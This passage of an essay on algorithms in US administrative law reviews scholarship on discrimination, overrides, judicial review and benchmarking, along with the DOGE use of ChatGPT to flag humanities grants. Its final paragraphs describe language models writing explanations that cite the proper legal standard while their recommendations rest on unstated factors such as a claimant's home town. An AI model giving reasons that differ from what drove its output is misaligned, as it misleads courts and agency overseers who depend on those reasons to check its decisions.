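Bell is therefore probably right about race. He may well be right about sex too, since even strong correlations have failed the less demanding test. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. About 2 percent of men aged 18 to 20 had been arrested for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of women, so the men were about eleven times as likely to be arrested. That correlation is stronger than the one in the invented truck-driver grid, but the Supreme Court still thought it too weak to justify the law.

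An agency could leave race out of an algorithm, but other variables might stand in for it and produce similar disparities. Coglianese and Lehr point out that the Constitution forbids only purposeful discrimination, so such an algorithm would often be lawful. They also expected courts to let agencies include race to reduce disparities, but that looks much less likely after *SFFA*.

A recent case involved a much cruder use of race. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, asked ChatGPT whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities involved diversity, equity and inclusion. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) found that hundreds of the answers depended solely on race, sex or another protected trait. For example, ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because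 the event had "significantly impacted Black civil rights". The judge applied strict scrutiny to the racial classifications and held that the grant terminations failed even rational-basis review. She also rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, calling ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", as PBS reported. Coglianese and Lehr would presumably agree with the result, since they never defended race as the sole ground for a decision.

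### Reasons written by a language model

Bell, like Coglianese and Lehr, wrote about algorithms that make predictions without giving reasons. ChatGPT, however, gave a short rationale for each grant it flagged. Many of these rationales were poor. A grant to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra was flagged because sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promoted diversity. But language models can also write plausible reasons, and agencies have begun to use these models to make rules.

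In 2017, Coglianese and Lehr thought that software might summarize public comments and fill in statements of fact, but that it could not explain a rule's background and purposes. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft whole rules with Google's Gemini, and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel said a draft should take no more than twenty minutes and that "we want good enough". At a demonstration for staff, the presenter reportedly described most of what goes into rules' preambles as "word salad". An agency uses the preamble to give its reasons and answer the public's comments, so the preamble is a large part of what a court examines in arbitrary-and-capricious review.

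A more modest use of AI is sorting comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Coglianese seems untroubled by this. At a July 2026 panel described in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, he recalled that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort them by hand, and said that software now does the job quickly and "rather effectively". Another speaker, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, warned that a black box could make it hard for a court to tell whether an agency had reasoned properly. Even sorting carries some legal risk after *Ohio v. EPA*, because a court may block a rule if the software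 misfiles an important objection and nobody answers it.

No court appears to have struck down a regulation because an agency used AI to draft it. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, suggests why in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules, and readers may be unable to detect it, so potential challengers do not know which rules to contest. Courts also generally presume that agencies have acted properly.

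The economist Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications without better decisions. This could weaken Bell's prediction that the truck-driver rule would fail because the agency would have no good reason to offer. A language model could supply a plausible one in seconds, perhaps that people who neglect their bills also neglect vehicle maintenance. The agency might publish that reason without checking it, and the rule could then survive unless a commenter or a judge asked for the evidence.

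## Who controls and reviews an automated decision

The more of a decision an agency hands to an algorithm, the harder it is to meet the last of Bell's norms, openness. The 2019 survey in "Government by Algorithm" found that agencies usually hadn't handed over very much.

### Federal tools in 2019

Engstrom and colleagues started with roughly 300 federal agencies and dropped those with fewer than 400 employees and those doing military or intelligence work. They then searched public sources for signs of machine learning at the remaining 142. They counted a use only if the agency had at least considered it for a core function, so machine learning in an economist's research paper did not count. They found 157 uses at 64 agencies. About 7 percent of the agencies accounted for 70 percent of the uses, and only a third of the uses were in full operation.

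The team's computer scientists rated 12 percent of the uses as highly sophisticated. That figure is uncertain because for 61 percent of the uses they could not find enough documentation to give a rating. Among the uses they could rate, 31 percent were highly sophisticated. Agency staff had built 53 percent of the tools, although much of the academic debate was about tools that agencies bought from contractors.

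ARTEMIS, the system for catching repeat insider traders, shows how people and algorithms typically shared the work. Companies file a form with the Securities and Exchange Commission when something important happens between their regular reports. Software sorts these forms and picks out events that may have tempted insiders to trade. If an official agrees that an event deserves a closer look, staff ask brokers for trading records, and a second algorithm searches them for unusual trades. It can compare these records only with those staff requested in earlier investigations. In effect, it compares suspects with other suspects rather than with ordinary traders, which may make it less accurate.

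The Social Security Administration had a different problem, inconsistency among its judges. It received more than 2.5 million disability claims in 2016, and nearly 700,000 went on to a hearing, where some judges granted over 90 percent of claims and others under 10 percent. The algorithm that moved promising claims up the queue did not directly affect this inconsistency, since the judges never saw its estimates. Another tool, Insight, checked their draft decisions and could raise more than thirty kinds of flag, for example when a draft cited a nonexistent regulation or applied a rule for the wrong age group. For hearing decisions, staff had to use Insight on those fully in the claimant's favor but could skip it for unfavorable ones, so the agency checked its awards more consistently than its refusals. In a survey of users by the agency's inspector general, 80 percent of respondents thought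 the flags were accurate, but only 30 percent thought Insight made their work faster.

Coglianese and Lehr distinguish supportive uses, in which an algorithm informs a person's decision, from determinative ones, in which its output decides the matter. Most of the tools in the survey were supportive, and none of the authors objects to such tools in principle. But the line between the two uses can be thin. In 2010 the Social Security Administration began letting examiners grant claims without consulting a medical expert if a predictive model had selected the claims as likely to succeed. Examiners still had to consult an expert before denying one of these claims. The model therefore affected whether a doctor looked at a claim, even though it did not grant benefits itself.

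### Binding algorithms and overrides

An agency that adopts an algorithm has to decide whether its officials must follow it. If they must, Bell expects the agency to need far fewer line-level officials, and those who remain to lose status. Data specialists would choose the training data, adjust the algorithm and keep it current. Agency leaders without technical training may find these specialists even harder to manage than the officials they replaced.

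The choice also has legal consequences. In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) suggests that courts could apply the existing test for legislative rules. An algorithm that dictates officials' decisions would have to go through public comment, while one that only gives them a risk score would not. This is a sensible starting point, but an agency might need a new round of comments whenever it revised the algorithm, because it can change a rule only by making another rule. Agencies would also have a reason to call an algorithm advisory even if their officials almost always followed it.

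If the algorithm is not binding, the agency has to decide when officials may override it. Bell doubts that overrides would improve results, citing Aziz Huq's article *The Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Overrides can introduce more mistakes than they correct. Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, and officials override 80 of its decisions. If 50 of the overrides correct a mistake, the other 30 introduce one, and the total falls to 80 errors. If only 30 correct a mistake, the other 50 introduce one, and the total rises to 120. Overrides help only when officials can pick out cases in which the algorithm is wrong more than half the time, even though it is wrong in only a tenth of cases overall.

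Bell also thinks opacity makes overrides harder to justify. An official who does not know how much weight the algorithm gave to a claimant's back injury cannot tell whether it gave too little. Investigators at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked for more information about why a tool had labeled certain investment advisers high risk. Bell's objection is good against overrides that weigh the same facts differently, but much weaker when the official knows something that was never in the data. If a pilot had a seizure last week and the medical file is a month old, the official can see that the algorithm's answer is out of date without understanding how the algorithm works.

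An agency could therefore limit overrides to cases where the official has facts the algorithm lacked, and require officials to record those facts. That would also ease Bell's other worry, that overrides would bring back the inconsistency the algorithm was supposed to remove. It would not help with an official who simply thinks the algorithm is too harsh.

Agencies can also control who sees the output. Engstrom describes how Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses risk scores for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff who take the calls use the scores to decide which families to investigate. The caseworkers who visit the homes do not see the scores, so a high score does not lead them to expect trouble.

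### Leaders, designers and contractors

Coglianese views control quite differently in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, the essay printed directly after Bell's in *Dædalus*. He thinks algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than officials are. An agency that needs thousands of people to run a national program has to accept that some will shirk or follow their own preferences. An algorithm has no career or friends to protect and optimizes for the objective its designers set. The designers have to state that objective mathematically, which might push Congress to write clearer statutes.

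Bell could be right that an agency head cannot tell precisely what policy an algorithm applies, even if the view he seems to contradict is also right. An algorithm trained to predict which disability claims judges would grant will make that prediction in the same way in every office. The agency head may know exactly what the algorithm is trained to predict and still not know how it treats a claim from a fifty-year-old with back pain and depression.

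Agency heads do not have this knowledge about human officials either. Coglianese cites a 2011 study that found the same enormous spread in grant rates among the fifteen most active judges in a single Social Security office, so the office was not applying a single policy. An opaque algorithm could be an improvement, since the agency could at least run test cases through it.

Bell has the stronger argument about the algorithm's objective. Someone has to turn "unable to work" into something a computer can calculate. The computer could predict what judges would have awarded or who will actually find a job, and choosing between these is a policy decision that may look like a technical one. Coglianese says that algorithms will be faithful as long as their designers are accountable to the public, but this assumes that leaders can supervise the designers, which Bell doubts.

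Engstrom summarizes these changes as discretion moving "up, over, and out", meaning up from line-level officials to managers, over from lawyers and economists to technologists, and out to private contractors. Coglianese writes mostly about managers gaining control, Bell about technologists, and Calo and Citron about contractors. Engstrom thinks it is too early to know which shift will be strongest, partly because frontline staff resist, for instance by deliberately working slowly or obscuring the data they enter.

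### Review by courts and the public

Courts usually defer to agencies but still have to understand what they are deferring to. Bell asks how judges, whom he describes as nonexpert and perhaps mostly afraid of technology, could review an algorithm. In a close case, an agency can often support either result, so a court that reversed only clear mistakes might rarely intervene. Huq and others have suggested that courts instead review the process that produced the algorithm.

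Bell finds this appealing and compares it to "hard look" review, which courts developed when Congress gave agencies power over complicated scientific subjects. Judges checked that the agency had considered the relevant factors, ignored the irrelevant ones and let the public take part, but they did not try to settle the science.

The analogy works for questions such as where the training data came from and whether anyone tested the result. It works less well for the question of whether the algorithm used irrelevant factors. If an algorithm relies on truck drivers' credit scores, its accuracy may be the only evidence that credit scores are relevant, and a judge would again face the nonintuitive correlation that Bell started from.

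Bell's authority for the approach is also weaker than his essay suggests. Bell quotes a 1976 opinion by Judge David Bazelon recommending that courts focus on agencies' procedures in highly technical areas. Two years later, in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court reversed the decision in that case and held that courts generally may not make agencies add procedures that no statute requires. Courts can still demand a reasoned explanation, as *State Farm* shows, but they have less freedom to design a review process for algorithms than Bell implies.

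In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2018) distinguish "fishbowl transparency", the public's ability to look in on government, from "reasoned transparency", which concerns the reasons government gives. They argue that neither requires anything close to total openness, and they expect courts to be satisfied with less. A general account of how an algorithm works might satisfy a judge reviewing the system as a whole, but it would do little for a member of Congress whose constituent wants to know why a neighbor with a similar record got a licence. Bell expects elected officials, and even more the public, to regard such fine distinctions between similar cases as arbitrary.

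In enforcement, however, too much openness can help violators avoid detection. One of the Securities and Exchange Commission's tools scans investment advisers' yearly filings for signs of fraud. If the commission published the wording that the tool searches for, dishonest advisers would avoid that wording. Bell adds that the published criteria might in effect replace the law that the agency is supposed to enforce.

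Protecting contractors' trade secrets is a worse reason for secrecy, since it serves the vendor's business rather than the enforcement of the law. Bell thinks the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, probably allows agencies to withhold proprietary code after a 2019 Supreme Court decision widened the exemption for confidential commercial information. In an endnote, Bell notes that agencies had built most of the surveyed tools themselves, so the problem looked smaller.

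Courts already seldom review enforcement choices. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court presumed that courts may not review an agency's decision not to act against someone, partly because such decisions depend on how the agency uses its limited resources. Engstrom argues that algorithms could weaken the case for this rule, since they gather an agency's scattered choices into one system whose patterns a court could examine. Automation might then make enforcement more open, contrary to Bell's general expectation. But Engstrom also warns that if courts relaxed the rule only for algorithms, agencies might give up useful ones to avoid review.

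### Prospective benchmarking

The most practical proposal for review is prospective benchmarking, in which an agency keeps a random share of cases for humans to decide and compares the results. Engstrom and Ho, who also co-wrote "Government by Algorithm", propose it in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020).

To test whether Insight leads to better decisions, the Social Security Administration could draw 500 cases at random and switch Insight off for them, leaving it on for the rest. The draw should be random because if judges could choose, the more careful ones might choose Insight, and the agency would mistake their care for the tool's effect. (The agency reported that another tool, which groups similar cases, had cut processing time by 12 percent, but its use was voluntary.) Experienced reviewers who did not know which cases had gone through Insight would then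 check those 500 decisions and 500 of the others.

If they find 75 faulty decisions without Insight and 50 with it, the error rate has dropped from 15 percent to 10 percent. With samples of this size, the real improvement could plausibly be from about one to nine percentage points, so the agency might want more cases before relying on the result. It would also repeat the exercise later, because the kinds of claims people bring may change and the tool may become outdated. Engstrom and Ho do not specify how many cases an agency should hold back or how often.

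They acknowledge that the comparison has weaknesses. Judges who have worked with Insight for years may look mainly for the errors it flags, even when it is turned off. Judges who fear for their jobs may take unusual care over the test cases. The comparison can also fail to reveal mistakes that people and software share. Insight checked claimants' abilities against a government dictionary of occupations that dated from the late 1990s. If the judges and the reviewers trusted the same dictionary, neither group would notice that a job listed in it no longer existed.

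Benchmarking would still address several of Bell's concerns. A judge or agency head with no technical training can understand that one group of decisions contained 75 errors and another contained 50. The method also works when a contractor's code is secret, because it needs only the results. But it does not produce a reason for any single decision or reveal to the agency head what policy the algorithm applies.

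Bell proposes no comparable remedy. The essay asks agencies to make algorithms more transparent and intuitive but does not describe how to do it or how to tell whether they have succeeded. Coglianese recommends much the same test in an endnote, with people and the algorithm deciding the same random cases and experts examining the discrepancies. Coglianese would do this before an agency gives up human decisions, whereas Engstrom and Ho want people to keep deciding a sample of cases afterwards. Their version is better suited to finding drift, and it gives some officials continued practice in deciding cases.

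Engstrom and Ho doubt that agencies will do this benchmarking unprompted, since they gain more from advertising successes than from finding failures. Congress or the president could require it. Courts could treat a decision made with an untested algorithm as arbitrary, though after *Vermont Yankee* they would have to present benchmarking as evidence a reasonable agency would want, not as a procedure they had invented. Congress could also reward benchmarking with greater judicial deference. In 2024, Engstrom again discussed deference as a reward, this time for careful design and oversight, but conceded that existing doctrine supported it less after *Loper Bright*.

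### Federal use since Bell wrote

The White House budget office listed 3,611 uses of artificial intelligence at 56 federal agencies for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, were in operation or in pilot projects, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The total is not comparable with the 157 uses that Engstrom and colleagues found, because they searched public sources and counted only machine learning for core functions.

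Even the yearly growth in federal AI uses is uncertain. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts it at 69 percent rather than 105 percent, which implies about 2,130 uses in 2024. Agencies report their own figures, some offices are unsure what to include, and the inventory leaves out whatever DOGE did.

Agencies must follow minimum risk-management practices to operate AI uses that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) treats as "high-impact". OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list each of these uses individually. This is closer to Engstrom and colleagues' task-by-task approach than to a single rule for all algorithms. But it depends on agencies classifying their own tools honestly, and FedScoop, a federal technology news site, found substantial variation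 in how they disclose high-impact uses.

Engstrom thinks critics worry too much about black-box algorithms. Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, wrongly flagged thousands of people for fraud and gave them only days to respond, but it ran on fixed instructions that a person could have read. Engstrom suspects that the larger danger lies in crude tools at state and local agencies that lack the skill to oversee them. The federal inventory does not cover those agencies, and nobody seems to have counted their tools. If Engstrom is right, Citron's 2008 article describes more of today's problems than Bell's essay does.

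Some of Bell's technical premises are now out of date. Bell noted that agencies had built most of their tools in-house, but they now also use commercial language models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The budget office considers it "impracticable" to list every use of off-the-shelf products separately, so secrecy about vendors' code probably matters more than it did in 2021. Bell also presumed that algorithms were ill-suited to conflicting testimony because it was unclear what the input data would be. A language model can take the transcript as input and write an assessment of both accounts. That doesn't mean an agency should rely on the assessment, and Bell's preference for evidence about the particular event still seems right.

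Language models can easily write a decision that explains its result to a court, so the premise that an algorithm might be unable to do this has changed the most. But nothing in the way they produce text ensures that the reasons they write are the ones that led to the result. For example, a model might recommend denying a disability claim and cite the claimant's work history, but recommend granting it when the agency changes only the claimant's home town. The written explanation would then have omitted a factor that affected the recommendation.

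Such an explanation could be worse than none. The labor board in *Allentown Mack* erred by announcing one standard and applying another. When an older algorithm produces no reasons, its output at least contains no false standard, and a court can see that the reasons are missing. A language model's output can cite the correct legal standard in every decision while its recommendations depend on something else, and a judge who read only the decisions would have no reason to suspect it.
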